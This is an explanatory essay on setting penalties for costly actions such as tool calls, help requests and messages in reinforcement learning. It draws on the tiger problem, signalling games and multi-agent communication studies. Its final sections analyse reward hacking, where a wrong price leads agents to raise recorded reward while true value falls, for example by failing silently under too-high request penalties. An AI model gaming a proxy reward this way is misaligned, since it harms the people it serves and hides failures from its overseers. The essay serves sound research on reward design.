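*Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a well-known problem in which an agent can repeat a penalized action. The agent stands before two closed doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. Opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100, and opening the other earns a reward of 10. Before opening a door, the agent can listen for the tiger, with a penalty of 1 each time. Each time it listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85.

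In their version, the tiger moves behind a random door each time the agent opens one, and the problem starts again. In a simpler version, the problem ends when the agent opens a door, and each listen carries a penalty c. A sound from the left cancels a sound from the right, so the agent only needs to remember which side is ahead and by how much. The best rule is to listen until one side leads by some number k and then open the door on the other side.

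With k = 2, the agent opens the wrong door with probability 0.15²/(0.85² + 0.15²), or about 3%. In general, the probability of error is e = 0.15ᵏ/(0.85ᵏ + 0.15ᵏ), and the expected reward from opening a door is 10 − 110e. Each listen moves the count towards the tiger's side by 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 on average. The final count averages k(1 − 2e) towards that side, so the expected number of listens is k(1 − 2e)/0.7.

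| Required lead k | Expected listens N | Wrong door | Expected reward from the door G | Price range where best |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | −45 | Above 38.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 15% | −6.5 | 7.8 to 38.5 |
| 2 | 2.68 | 3.0% | 6.68 | 1.75 to 7.8 |
| 3 | 4.24 | 0.55% | 9.40 | 0.34 to 1.75 |
| 4 | 5.70 | 0.10% | 9.89 | 0.06 to 0.34 |

The best strategy switches between two neighbouring rules when the penalty per listen equals the difference in G divided by the difference in N. Going from a lead of one to a lead of two raises G by 13.18 and adds 1.68 listens, so it is worthwhile up to a penalty of about 7.8 per listen. The penalty can more than quadruple, from 1.8 to 7.7, without changing the best strategy.

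When listening is less accurate, the agent should listen more if the penalty is low, but stop at a lower penalty. Suppose each listen is only 65% accurate. At a penalty of 1, the agent should now wait for a lead of four instead of three, which takes about 11 listens on average instead of four. But it should give up listening altogether once the penalty passes 16.5, compared with 38.5 when listening is more accurate. An increase in penalized actions is therefore not by itself evidence that the penalty has stopped working.

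### A student experiment on tool calls

In *Learning When to Use Tools*, a small project for a reinforcement learning course at Stanford, Srinivasan tested seven values of the penalty for a tool call. The agent was a network of about 6,000 parameters, not a language model, and the tasks were artificial. The project is useful mainly because its environment is simple enough to compare the results with the theory.

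Each episode contains one task, which may require arithmetic, looking up a fact, or both. The agent can think (which does nothing), use a calculator, look something up, or answer, and it has at most ten steps. The environment doesn't label the kind of task, so the agent has to infer it from what else it observes. If it answers without the right tool, it is correct with probability 0.9 on easy tasks, 0.5 on medium tasks and 0.1 on hard ones. With the right tool, it nearly always succeeds. A correct answer adds 1 to the reward, each step subtracts 0.01, and each tool call subtracts a further penalty that Srinivasan varied. He trained three agents at each penalty and tested each agent on 200 tasks.

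| Price per call | Accuracy | Calls per task | Calls on easy tasks | Calls on medium tasks | Calls on hard tasks | Cost-adjusted score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.998 | 1.285 | 1.27 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 0.870 |
| 0.05 | 0.982 | 1.015 | 0.54 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 0.880 |
| 0.10 | 0.975 | 0.813 | 0.00 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0.894 |
| 0.20 | 0.973 | 0.808 | 0.00 | 1.28 | 1.29 | 0.892 |
| 0.30 | 0.925 | 0.595 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.16 | 0.866 |
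| 0.50 | 0.727 | 0.223 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.704 |
| 1.00 | 0.535 | 0.000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.535 |

As the penalty coefficient rose, the best strategy went from 1.285 tool calls per task to none, and its accuracy fell from 0.998 to 0.535. It stopped using tools on easy tasks first, where they helped least, then on medium tasks, and finally on hard ones, where they helped most.

The break-even penalties imply that the trade-off changes in steps, although Srinivasan describes it as smooth. A task that needs one tool gains 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 from the call, less 0.01 for the extra step, so its break-even penalty is about 0.09, 0.49 or 0.89. A task that needs both tools gains nothing from one call alone, so the same gain is spread over two calls and the break-even penalty per call is about 0.04, 0.24 or 0.44. As in the three-policy example, no penalty makes a single call the best choice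 on such a task.

Those six thresholds account for most of the table. Calls barely changed between 0.10 and 0.20, where there are no thresholds. At 0.30, the agents should have given up only the medium tasks that need both tools, and average calls on medium tasks did fall to about what the one-tool tasks alone would need. At 0.50, only hard one-tool tasks should still get a call. The fit is looser at 0.05, where the agents made fewer calls on easy tasks than they should have, and at 0.30, where they had already dropped a few calls on hard tasks.

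Agents trained with a penalty of 0.10 per tool call had the highest cost-adjusted score, but that score is itself accuracy minus 0.1 for each tool call. Agents should do well on a score that uses the same penalty as their training, so the result shows that training worked but gives no reason to think that 0.10 is a good penalty elsewhere. If the score subtracted 0.3 per call instead, the same seven rows would favour the agents trained at 0.30, which would score 0.747, compared with 0.731 for those trained at 0.10.

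The trained agents also nearly pass the straight-line check. At the penalty coefficient a group was trained with, its recorded reward, including the step cost, is at most about 0.01 below any other group's reward at that same coefficient.

In a second environment, one correct call was necessary and sufficient for every task. The agents made one call at every tested penalty up to 0.5 and none at 1.0. Making no calls at 1.0 is the correct response, though Srinivasan calls it a collapse. At that penalty, a call and its extra step subtract 1.01 from the reward, and the success they bring adds only 1.

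### Why a coefficient does not carry over to another task

The penalty at which the best strategy changes, like the break-even penalty, grows in proportion to the task rewards. Their scale can be easy to overlook when the reward is a measure of error. For example, if a forecaster is penalized for squared error and for each request for advice, switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit makes every squared error 3.24 times as large. A request penalty that used to discourage requests may then no longer do so.

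The number of calls a task needs matters as much as the penalty coefficient. If a success is worth 1 and requires one call, the call is worthwhile at any penalty below 1. If it requires twenty calls, none of them useful on its own, the break-even penalty is 0.05 per call. A penalty of 0.1 per call would hardly affect an agent on the one-call task but would make it abandon the twenty-call task.

In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) try to correct for this. In their system, a cheaper language model does the work, and a small controller decides when it should consult a stronger one. They set the penalty for each consultation by dividing the average cost of a consultation by the average cost of consulting at every opportunity, then multiplying by a coefficient λ. This makes λ roughly the total penalty for consulting throughout a task, measured in solved tasks. If consulting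 throughout means four calls, λ = 0.10 gives a penalty of 0.025 per call.

On a set of real software repairs, raising λ from 0.10 to 0.35 and then 0.50 reduced consultations from 2.78 to 2.03 and 1.55 per task. Success fell from 48.0% to 34.0% and 29.3%. Consultations fell as λ rose, as the theory requires, but the policy for 0.35 fails the straight-line check. Compared with the policy for 0.10, it makes 0.75 fewer consultations per task and its success rate is 0.14 lower, a trade that raises the reward only if the penalty per consultation is above about 0.19. A fully consulted task has three or four calls, so λ = 0.35 penalizes each consultation by only 0.09 to 0.12. On these test tasks, the policy for 0.10 would therefore have had the higher recorded reward even at λ = 0.35. One likely reason is that Sowietzki and colleagues didn't retrain at the higher values of λ but recalculated the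 policies from runs collected at 0.10, which contain less evidence about the situations that a policy with fewer consultations would reach.

Discounting changes the effective penalty because the agent is penalized immediately but usually succeeds later. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a success 100 steps away is worth only 0.37 now, so a penalty of 0.05 has the same effect as one of about 0.14 without discounting. Near the end of the task, the effective penalty falls back to about 0.05, which gives a discounted agent a reason to delay its requests. Sowietzki and colleagues turned discounting off to avoid this bias towards late consultation.

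The bias also weakens the guarantee that a higher penalty means fewer penalized actions. With discounting, the proof applies only to the discounted count. At a discount factor of 0.9, one request now counts as 1, while two requests ten steps later count as 0.70 in total. Raising the penalty could therefore lead the agent to replace one early request with two late ones, which would interrupt the helper more often.

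In the tiger problem, the best strategy depends on episode length. With a listening penalty of 1, the agent in the one-shot version should wait for a lead of three. In the original version, which restarts after each door, the best long-run plan is to wait for a lead of two, as Kaelbling and colleagues found. The plans differ because listening in the original version also delays the next chance to earn 10. A lead of two yields 3.99 per round over an average of 3.68 steps, or 1.08 per step. A lead of three yields more per round, 5.16, but takes 5.24 steps, or 0.98 per step. Without discounting, a lead of two would narrowly win even if listening had no penalty.

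The best plan also changes when only a few decisions remain. With two left, the agent in the original problem should listen first even if it is nearly certain where the tiger is, because opening a door would move the tiger and leave the agent with no information for its last decision. With four left, an agent that is nearly certain should open a door at once.

A single environment setting can greatly affect how large the penalty must be to change the best strategy. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents in a grid world to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also had artificial needs that grew over time, and they earned a reward for relieving them. One action reset all the needs without helping with the task, and Metoyer applied a fixed penalty to each use. On a simplified grid, the best policy stops using the reset when the penalty exceeds 0.0114 if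 the needs grow by 1/160 per step, or 0.035 if they grow by 1/40.

The trained agents' behavior changed more abruptly than those thresholds imply. With slow-growing needs, they learned the task in 1 of 20 training runs with no penalty, in 3 of 20 at a penalty of 0.01, and in all 20 at 0.1 and at 1. The best policy on the simplified grid reaches the goal at every penalty, and at 0.01 it uses the reset once. The trained agents at 0.01 kept using the reset throughout long episodes. So the sharp improvement between 0.01 and 0.1 came largely from what the agents managed to learn, and a designer couldn't have predicted it from the thresholds alone.

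The effect of a penalty also depends on the agent's skill. Suppose further training raises the running example's success rate on medium jobs from 0.6 to 0.85. The break-even penalty for those jobs drops from 0.4 to 0.15, so at a penalty of 0.2 the agent should stop asking for help with them. If 0.2 reflects the actual burden of a request on the helper, the designer should keep it, since the agent now needs less help. If the designer chose 0.2 to produce a certain number of requests, they have to search for a new penalty, because the agent now makes fewer requests.

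## Costs on signals that another agent must act on

A message helps its sender only if another agent acts on it. The earlier examples treated the helper as part of the environment, answering every request with a fixed chance of being right. A helper that is a learning agent decides whether to respond based on how useful earlier messages were. If it responds to a share r of messages and each response is worth b to the sender, the sender should send a message when rb exceeds the penalty c. This is the same break-even rule, except that r now depends on c, because the penalty changes when the sender sends messages, which changes what the helper can infer from them and how often it responds.

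### Cheap talk and costly signalling

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not directly affect anyone's payoff. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines it as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a company that must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Only Sally knows her ability. If she prefers the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie and the company can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, so the company learns nothing from the claim.

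Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed the cases in between, such as when Sally wants the company to overestimate her ability a little. She then reports only a rough range for her ability, and the range gets rougher as her interests diverge from the company's. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) cites simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which reinforcement-learning agents' messages similarly tended to become less informative as the sender's bias grew.

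Communication can fail even when the sender and receiver have identical interests. In a "babbling" equilibrium, the sender's messages are unrelated to the truth and the receiver ignores them. This is an equilibrium because neither can gain by changing only their own strategy. Farrell and Rabin show that cheap talk always allows such an equilibrium, though they doubt that people who share a language would end up in it. That reason for doubt doesn't apply to agents that start training without a language.

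In costly signalling, the sender takes a burdensome action that a sender with different information would not be willing to copy. The standard reference is the work of the economist Michael Spence, and the usual example is an able worker who gets an education that a less able one would find too hard. In biology, Amotz Zahavi proposed a related idea in 1975, that elaborate male ornaments demonstrate genetic quality because they make survival harder (Penn and Számadó, 2019, *The Handicap Principle*).

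In Spence's signalling model, the cost of a signal depends on the sender's private information. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) applies this to reinforcement learning by describing a signalling game as one with a communication action whose cost differs by type of sender. A per-action cost, however, is the same for every sender. Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, calls such a uniform cost "money burning" and notes that it can still make a signal credible.

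A uniform cost can make a signal believable when senders value the response differently. In Farrell and Rabin's second example, the demanding job is worth 2 to Sally whatever her ability, while the undemanding job is worth 0 to her if she is able and 1 if she isn't. An able Sally therefore gains 2 from getting the demanding job and a less able Sally gains only 1, so a fee between 1 and 2 for claiming high ability would make the claim believable. If the fee were below 1, both would make the claim if the company believed it, and if it were above 2, neither would. If both gained the same amount from the demanding job, no uniform fee could separate them.

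### The Signaler-Responder game

*The Signaler-Responder Game* (Bhuckory and Krishnamachari, 2024) studies a simple case in which a uniform cost per signal can work. In each round, the signaler has a need with probability p. It can signal never, always, only when in need, or only when not in need. The responder either responds to signals or ignores them. Both agents gain 1 when a response meets a real need. The responder loses a trip cost for each response. The signaler loses c for each signal and a further amount, set here to 0.5, for each unmet need.

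Suppose the signaler is in need with probability 0.1, a trip costs the responder 0.8, and responding to a signaler in need earns it 1. If the signaler always signals, each response earns 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7 on average, so the responder stays where it is. If the signaler signals only when in need, each response earns 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the responder should go.

When signals carry no penalty, the signaler has no reason to prefer either of these strategies, because signaling without need doesn't change its payoff. Any positive penalty c, even 0.01, makes a signal sent without need a pure loss. A signaler in need gains 1 and avoids a loss of 0.5 if the responder comes, so it should signal at any penalty up to 1.5. Between 0 and 1.5, both signals and silence can perfectly reveal whether the signaler is in need. Above 1.5, the signaler stays silent even when in need, so the responder can no longer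 infer anything from silence.

Within that range, a higher penalty reduces the signaler's reward and its tolerance for missed responses without making its signals more accurate. A signaler that expects a response half the time gains 0.75 on average from signaling a need, before the penalty, so a penalty of 0.8 stops it from signaling.

Mutual silence is also an equilibrium, whatever the size of the penalty. The signaler gains nothing by sending signals that the responder ignores, and the responder gains nothing by being ready to respond if no signals come. A small penalty therefore makes honest communication possible but doesn't ensure that agents find it.

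Bhuckory and Krishnamachari tested what two agents would learn using Thompson sampling, a method in which an agent keeps a probability distribution over something it doesn't know, draws a value from it, and acts as if that value were true. The signaler had to learn how often needs arose and how often the responder came. The responder had to learn how often a signal meant there was a need. Each run lasted up to 20,000 rounds.

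| Signal price | Trip cost | Need probability | Signaler learned to | Responder learned to |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Signal only when in need | Respond |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | Never signal | Ignore signals |
| 0 | 2 | 0.8 | Mix constant and need-only signalling equally | Ignore signals |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Mix constant and need-only signalling equally | Respond |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Mix constant and need-only signalling equally | Ignore signals |

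The last two rows differ only in how common needs are. With the equal mix of strategies, about 89% of signals are genuine when needs are common, so the responder gains by answering. When needs are rare, only about 18% are genuine, and the responder ignores all signals, including those it would have gained by answering.

Bhuckory and Krishnamachari simulated rare needs only with free signals, so they left out the most useful comparison, a small positive signal price. The theory predicts that a price of 0.01 could restore communication when needs are rare. The silent run also does not isolate the effect of an excessive signal price, because they raised the trip cost to 2 as well. A responder that earns 1 for a trip costing 2 should stay put even if the signals are honest.

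When the researchers changed the rewards and costs partway through a run, the agents adapted slowly because they first had to unlearn strong beliefs. Resetting their beliefs to the starting values after each change made the agents adapt much faster, though the simulation notified both agents when a change happened.

### When the agents must first learn what messages mean

The responder in this game only has to decide whether to come, so the signal needs no interpretation. *Over-communicate no more* (Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues, 2022) studies a harder problem, in which two agents have to develop a code. A speaker sees an entire maze, and a listener walks through it, seeing at most the three squares ahead. The target is in one of four corners, and the shortest route takes nine steps and includes two junctions. Both agents earn a reward of 1 if the listener reaches the target within 100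 steps. At each step, the speaker sends either a null message or one of four symbols, which have no meaning at first.

When messages carried no penalty, all the pairs learned the task, and their speakers sent a message at every step. The researchers then subtracted a fixed penalty of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 for each message other than the null one. With this penalty, very few pairs learned to reach the target reliably. Speakers cut back on messages at the start of training, before the listeners had learned to interpret any, so the listeners had little to learn from.

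An excessive penalty can hardly explain this. A listener that sees a little of the maze needs only two messages, one at each junction, and at the lowest setting their penalties total 0.02, against a reward of 1. The middle penalty of 0.05 worked best of the three, so a lower penalty was not reliably safer. The difficulty is that a message has no value until the listener understands it, but the speaker incurs the penalty from the first episode.

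Kalinowska and colleagues also tried a delayed penalty, which started at zero and rose in stages, typically once a pair was succeeding on more than 90% of episodes. These pairs learned about as reliably as pairs with no penalty, but sent only slightly fewer messages. At a penalty of 0.05 per message, cutting nine messages to two would reduce the total penalty by 0.35 per episode. But if only the speaker changes, sending fewer messages may confuse a listener that has learned to follow an instruction at every step, so both agents may have to change together before either benefits.

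In a third arrangement, the listener had to stay in place for a step to request each message. Listeners with partial sight learned to ask about 2.06 times per episode, close to the ideal of two, mostly at the junctions. Those without sight asked about 9.76 times, against an ideal of nine. The pairs succeeded as reliably as with free messages. In two other mazes, pairs in this arrangement also communicated least, though in some mazes their routes were slightly longer.

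Losing a turn reduces the discounted reward only slightly. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, delaying a reward nine steps away by one more step lowers its present value by about 0.009, roughly the same as the smallest fixed penalty. A listener that can't yet find the target has no reward to delay, so it loses almost nothing by asking while the pair is still developing its code. The lost turn starts to matter only as the pair learns to succeed. The arrangement also moved the decision to communicate, and the resulting loss, from the speaker to the listener, who is better placed to know when it needs directions. The experiment changed all of this at once, so it can't show which difference mattered most.

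### Teams that exchange many messages

In *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Vijay, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) had reported the same early silence in larger teams. Their method, ECNet, penalises each message in only half of the training episodes and tells the agents which kind they are in. The agents can therefore learn useful messages in the episodes without a penalty and learn to send fewer messages in the others. Without this alternation, agents in some configurations stopped communicating entirely.

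In one of their tests, ten agents searched a 20-by-20 grid for a stationary target, each seeing only the four neighbouring squares. An episode succeeded if all ten were on the target's square at the same time. The table compares two ways of combining incoming messages. In CommNet, an agent averages them, while in TarMAC it gives more weight to the ones that seem relevant.

| Message system | Penalty | Success | Messages per episode |
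|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 14% | 0 |
| TarMAC | 0 | 81% | 711 |
| TarMAC | 0.001 | 83% | 182 |
| TarMAC | 0.01 | 21% | 7 |
| CommNet | 0 | 79% | 711 |
| CommNet | 0.001 | 50% | 89 |
| CommNet | 0.01 | 59% | 25 |

With TarMAC, a small penalty removed about three quarters of the messages without measurably reducing success, while a penalty ten times larger removed nearly all the messages and most of the success. But with CommNet, agents trained with a penalty of 0.01 earned a higher task return with fewer messages than agents trained with 0.001, so training at 0.001 cannot have found the best policy for that penalty. Vijay and colleagues also tuned the penalties to reach the levels of success and communication they wanted, so the favourable TarMAC result came from searching over penalty values.

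In Farooq and Iqbal's (2026) *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, four simulated robots search a grid for several targets among moving obstacles. Each robot has a learned gate that controls when it sends a message. One penalty subtracts 0.1 from the team's reward whenever a robot communicates. A second penalty, in the training objective, grows with the probability of opening the gate.

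| Penalties used | Success | Bits sent per episode |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither | 35.2% | 2,891 |
| Reward penalty only | 37.1% | 1,245 |
| Gate penalty only | 36.8% | 1,090 |
| Both | 38.8% | 800 |

The penalties cut communication by 72%, and success rose by 3.6 percentage points. The reward penalty was small compared with the rewards of 5 for discovering a target and 10 for extracting it. The fall in communication is too large to doubt, but the gain in success is less certain. This comparison has no error bars, and in the main experiments success rates had standard deviations of about two to three points across eight training runs. Stricter gates that cut communication to 450 and then 200 bits lowered success to 32.1% and then 18.9%, the latter not far above the 13.8% that robots achieved without communicating.

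Farooq and Iqbal tested only one simulated task, and all of these experiments used small networks. *Communication to Completion* (2025) reports that mainstream frameworks for teams of language models rarely represent costs such as waiting for a reply or interrupting another agent's work.

### Does a price make signals more informative?

Farooq and Iqbal's robots communicated heavily when they found a target or met an obstacle, and almost never during routine movement. The Signaler-Responder game suggests that a cost on messages makes each one more informative if the sender gains from a response only when it is in need and the receiver adapts to the quality of the signals. If there are no needless messages to remove, a cost may only suppress useful ones. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (2026) reports that cooperative teams trained under lower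 communication costs shared more information and found better joint strategies.

The first premise fails when a sender also benefits from unnecessary help. Biologists study this case with John Maynard Smith's Sir Philip Sidney game. A child is either needy or healthy, and its parent can't tell which. The child may send a costly signal, and the parent then decides whether to give it food. Suppose food is worth 0.8 to a needy child and 0.4 to a healthy one, the parent loses 0.3 by giving it up, and each values the other's welfare half as much as its own. The parent wants to feed only a needy child. But after subtracting half of the parent's loss, food is still worth 0.65 to a needy child and 0.25 to a healthy one, so both want it. Signaling is fully honest only if the signal's cost is between 0.25 and 0.65.

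*An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) examines what happens when the cost is too low to deter every healthy child from signalling. In a "hybrid" equilibrium, every needy child signals, some healthy ones do too, and the parent responds only some of the time. If 30% of children are needy in the example above, half of all signals come from needy children, the proportion at which the parent is indifferent between giving food and keeping it. This proportion is the same at every positive cost below 0.25. Doubling the cost from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the parent's response rate from 40% to 80% but does not make the signals more informative.

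In Kane and Zollman's simulated evolution, populations reached partial honesty much more often than full honesty, and full honesty was rarer when signals cost more. A cost high enough for full honesty can also leave the receiver worse off than if there were no signals. At a cost of 0.25, the receiving parent gains 0.1 from feeding a needy child but counts half of the signal's cost, 0.125, as its own loss. A designer faces the same loss if the penalty stands for a real expense, but not if it is only a number in the training reward.

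Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, show mathematically that honest signals can be free, or even beneficial to the sender, at equilibrium, as long as a dishonest signal would leave its sender worse off. In the example, a penalty slightly above 0.25 on signals from healthy children would be enough, and needy children could signal for free. To do the same, a designer would have to find out afterwards whether the need was real, and the penalty would also fall on agents that raised a false alarm in good faith.

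An alarm may also benefit someone other than the sender. Suppose a lookout robot sees a fire approaching a colleague. A warning is worth 1 to the colleague and nothing to the lookout. Without a penalty on signals, the lookout is indifferent between warning and staying silent. A penalty of 0.01 per signal, which separated real needs from false ones in the Signaler-Responder game, makes silence its best choice even when the fire is real. Penalising only false alarms would not help much, because a lookout with any doubt about the fire would still do better to stay silent. To have a reason to warn, the lookout needs a share of the colleague's benefit that is larger than the penalty.

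Vijay and colleagues built a task in which one of five agents knows which of 20 actions earns a reward and can earn it without telling the others. In one configuration, a penalty cut the informed agent's messages from 76 to about 1.8 per episode. That agent still earned 18.6 out of a possible 20, while the other agents' average fell from 18.4 to 4.6. One version of ECNet treats sending a message as an ordinary action. The researchers trained the decision to send on the team's average reward, so that the benefit to the receivers counted. In the best configuration of this version, the informed agent sent about 6.5 messages and the receivers earned 17.1.

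The second premise fails when the responder already ignores almost all signals. Suppose the responder has learned from free signals to answer only one in 200, and the designer then introduces a penalty of 0.01 per signal. Signals from a sender in need would now be worth answering, but the sender expects to gain only 1.5/200 = 0.0075 from each one, which is less than the penalty, so it stops signalling. The responder then gets no evidence that signals have become reliable. To avoid this, the designer could make the responder answer a sample of signals for a while after introducing the penalty.

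## How a wrong price produces reward hacking

A wrong price can lead to reward hacking even if the agent finds no trick, the reward function counts every request correctly, and training finds the best policy. The recorded reward can rise while the true value falls.

To see why, compare two policies. Policy 1 makes more requests than policy 2 and has a higher task return. The break-even price between them is the extra return per extra request:

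ρ = (G₁ − G₂)/(N₁ − N₂)

The right price, c*, is the one at which G − c*N ranks policies as the designer would. If the designer sets a higher price c, and ρ lies between c* and c, then policy 1 is better for the designer but policy 2 scores higher. If the price is too low and ρ lies between c and c*, the reverse holds, and the agent raises its score by making requests that aren't worth the helper's time.

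In the running example, suppose the right penalty per request is 0.2 but the designer sets it to 0.5. Asking on a medium job adds 0.4 before the penalty, so it is worthwhile at 0.2 but not at 0.5. An agent that asks on medium and hard jobs has a true value of 0.833, compared with 0.767 for one that asks only on hard jobs. Their recorded rewards are 0.633 and 0.667 respectively, so training favours the agent that asks only on hard jobs, even though its true value is lower.

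The damage has an upper limit. Let G* and N* belong to the best policy at the right price, and G and N to the best policy at the charged price. Because the second policy is best at c, G − cN is at least G* − cN*, so G* − G is at most c(N* − N). The loss of true value is (G* − G) − c*(N* − N), and therefore

loss ≤ (c − c*)(N* − N)

In the example, the limit is 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1, and the actual loss is 0.067. The limit is less reassuring on long tasks, where a small error in the price applies to many actions. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an extreme case in which the error is a small reward instead of a charge. The proxy slightly rewards reaching an intermediate goal that is useful only as a step towards the final one. The agent can collect that reward repeatedly by staying at the intermediate goal, so the policy with the highest average proxy reward never reaches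 the final goal.

### Why almost any two prices conflict

If the agent can choose only among a fixed set of policies, a small error in the price may not change their ranking. For the eight policies in the running example, no value of ρ lies between 0.1 and 0.25, so any two prices in that range rank all eight in the same order. Raising the price from 0.2 to 0.3 moves asking on easy and medium jobs from above never asking to below it. But neither policy is the best at either price, so a fully trained agent would behave the same way at both.

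If the agent can also randomize between actions, even penalties of 0.2 and 0.24 rank some policies differently. A policy that asks on every easy job and two thirds of medium jobs scores 0.011 higher than never asking when the penalty is 0.2, but 0.011 lower when it is 0.24.

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues described earlier generalises this. Two rewards that never conflict must rank all policies identically, unless one ranks them all equal. The theorem covers tasks with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent can reach every state. The rewards may depend only on the current state, the action and the next state, and the policy's probabilities may depend only on the current state. The set of policies must also contain an open set, which means that it includes some policy whose action probabilities can all shift slightly, in any combination, without the policy leaving the set.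 The theorem makes no other assumptions about how actions change the state.

The condition holds for the set of all stochastic policies, the set of policies whose recorded reward is within any fixed distance of the best, and the set of policies that nearly always choose one action in each state. A designer therefore can't rule out conflicts by assuming that the agent will be well trained or almost deterministic.

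This happens because expected return is linear in visit counts. On a graph of G against N, policies with the same recorded reward at price c lie on a line of slope c, and policies with the same true value lie on a line of slope c*. The two lines through a given policy form a wedge on each side of it, and any policy inside a wedge is better than the given one by one measure and worse by the other. In the running example, small changes in the probabilities of asking can move a policy in any direction on the graph, so some nearby policy falls inside a wedge, however narrow it is. The general proof gives each state-action pair its own axis and uses flat surfaces instead of lines.

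Two different prices can still be equivalent in special cases. If every job were medium, each request would add exactly 0.4, all policies would lie on one line, and prices of 0.1 and 0.3 would rank them identically. With two or more kinds of job that benefit differently from help, any two different prices rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders.

For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that if at least two of the policies have different visit counts, every reward function has another that never reverses its ranking of two policies, isn't equivalent to it, and still distinguishes some policies. Among the eight fixed policies, the reward functions with prices of 0.2 and 0.25 are such a pair, because raising the price from 0.2 to 0.25 creates ties but reverses no rankings.

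### When the reward leaves out the harm of failure

A designer can measure the helper's time correctly and still set the wrong price. Suppose a request really costs 0.2, and each failure does harm of 4 that the reward omits, perhaps because a customer loses data. The true value per job is then

G − 0.2N − 4(1 − G) = 5G − 0.2N − 4

Dividing the true value by 5 and dropping the constant doesn't change how it ranks policies, so it gives the same ranking as G − 0.04N. The right price per request is therefore 0.04, and a designer who charges the actual cost of 0.2 charges five times the right price. In general, if a success earns v, a failure does harm h that the reward omits, and a request costs w, the right price is wv/(v + h).

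| Price | Agent asks on | Requests per job | Jobs failed | Recorded reward | Recorded reward of always asking | True value |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.04 | All jobs | 1 | 0% | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | Medium and hard jobs | 0.667 | 3.3% | 0.833 | 0.800 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | Hard jobs | 0.333 | 16.7% | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.10 |
| 1 | No jobs | 0 | 43.3% | 0.567 | 0 | −1.17 |

At a price of 0.5, the trained agent has a higher recorded reward than an agent that always asks for help (0.667 compared with 0.5), but a much lower true value (0.1 compared with 0.8). Counting the omitted harm makes asking worthwhile even on easy jobs. Help prevents one failure in ten on these jobs, and each failure matters five times as much with the harm included, so a request is worth 0.5 and has a real cost of 0.2.

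The designer could charge 0.04, or keep the price at 0.2 and subtract 4 for each failure. These corrections are equivalent only if every failure does the same harm. Suppose instead that only failures on easy jobs do the extra harm, and a request costs 0.45. Help is worth 0.5 on easy jobs, 0.4 on medium ones and 0.8 on hard ones, so the agent should ask on easy and hard jobs but not on medium ones. No price produces this, because the recorded gain from asking is still smallest on easy jobs, so the designer has to include the harm itself in the reward.

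Optimising a reward that leaves out some relevant features can in theory push the true reward arbitrarily low, according to a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that Skalse and colleagues cite. The result assumes that each further improvement to a feature brings less benefit and takes more from the other features.

### Experiments with misweighted rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards and then scored them on the true rewards. Four of the nine were misweighted: they included the right goals but gave them the wrong relative importance. In simulated traffic, one reward penalised acceleration too little and another penalised lane changes too little. The third gave too little weight to health in managing an epidemic, and the fourth to smooth flying in the Atari game *Riverraid*.

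In the researchers' summary, only one misweighted reward, which underpenalised lane changes, made the true reward fall, and it did so abruptly as the networks grew. Wrong weights are therefore often harmless, at least over the range tested. But the summary depends on what the researchers varied. In *Riverraid*, which they list as unaffected, longer training on the misweighted reward first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

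All four rewards penalised something too little, so the experiments provide little evidence about penalties that are too large. A fifth reward, closer to a per-action cost, penalised shooting in *Riverraid*, where the true reward was the game score. Larger networks generally shot less but flew better and survived longer, so they scored more points. The wrong penalty did no harm there because the behaviour it encouraged also increased the true reward.

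Across the nine rewards, more capable agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. The running example with omitted harm shows how this can happen at a price of 0.2. An agent that can't tell the three kinds of job apart should always ask, since help adds 0.433 on average. Its recorded reward and true value are then both 0.8. Once it learns to recognise easy jobs, it stops asking on them, which raises its recorded reward to 0.833 but lowers its true value to 0.7.

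### Too many requests or too few

If the price is too low, the people who answer the requests soon notice. With 300 jobs, 100 of each kind, an agent that always asks sends 100 requests about easy jobs, and it would have succeeded on about 90 of those without help. The people answering are likely to complain, and the designer can read the requests to see which were unnecessary.

If the price is too high, people receive no needless requests, so they have nothing to complain about. At a price of 0.5, the agent sends 100 requests, all useful and all about hard jobs. It sends none about the other 200 jobs and fails on about 50 of them. The designer sees useful requests, with fewer interruptions and a higher recorded reward than constant asking would produce. At a price of 1, the agent sends no requests and fails on about 130 jobs.

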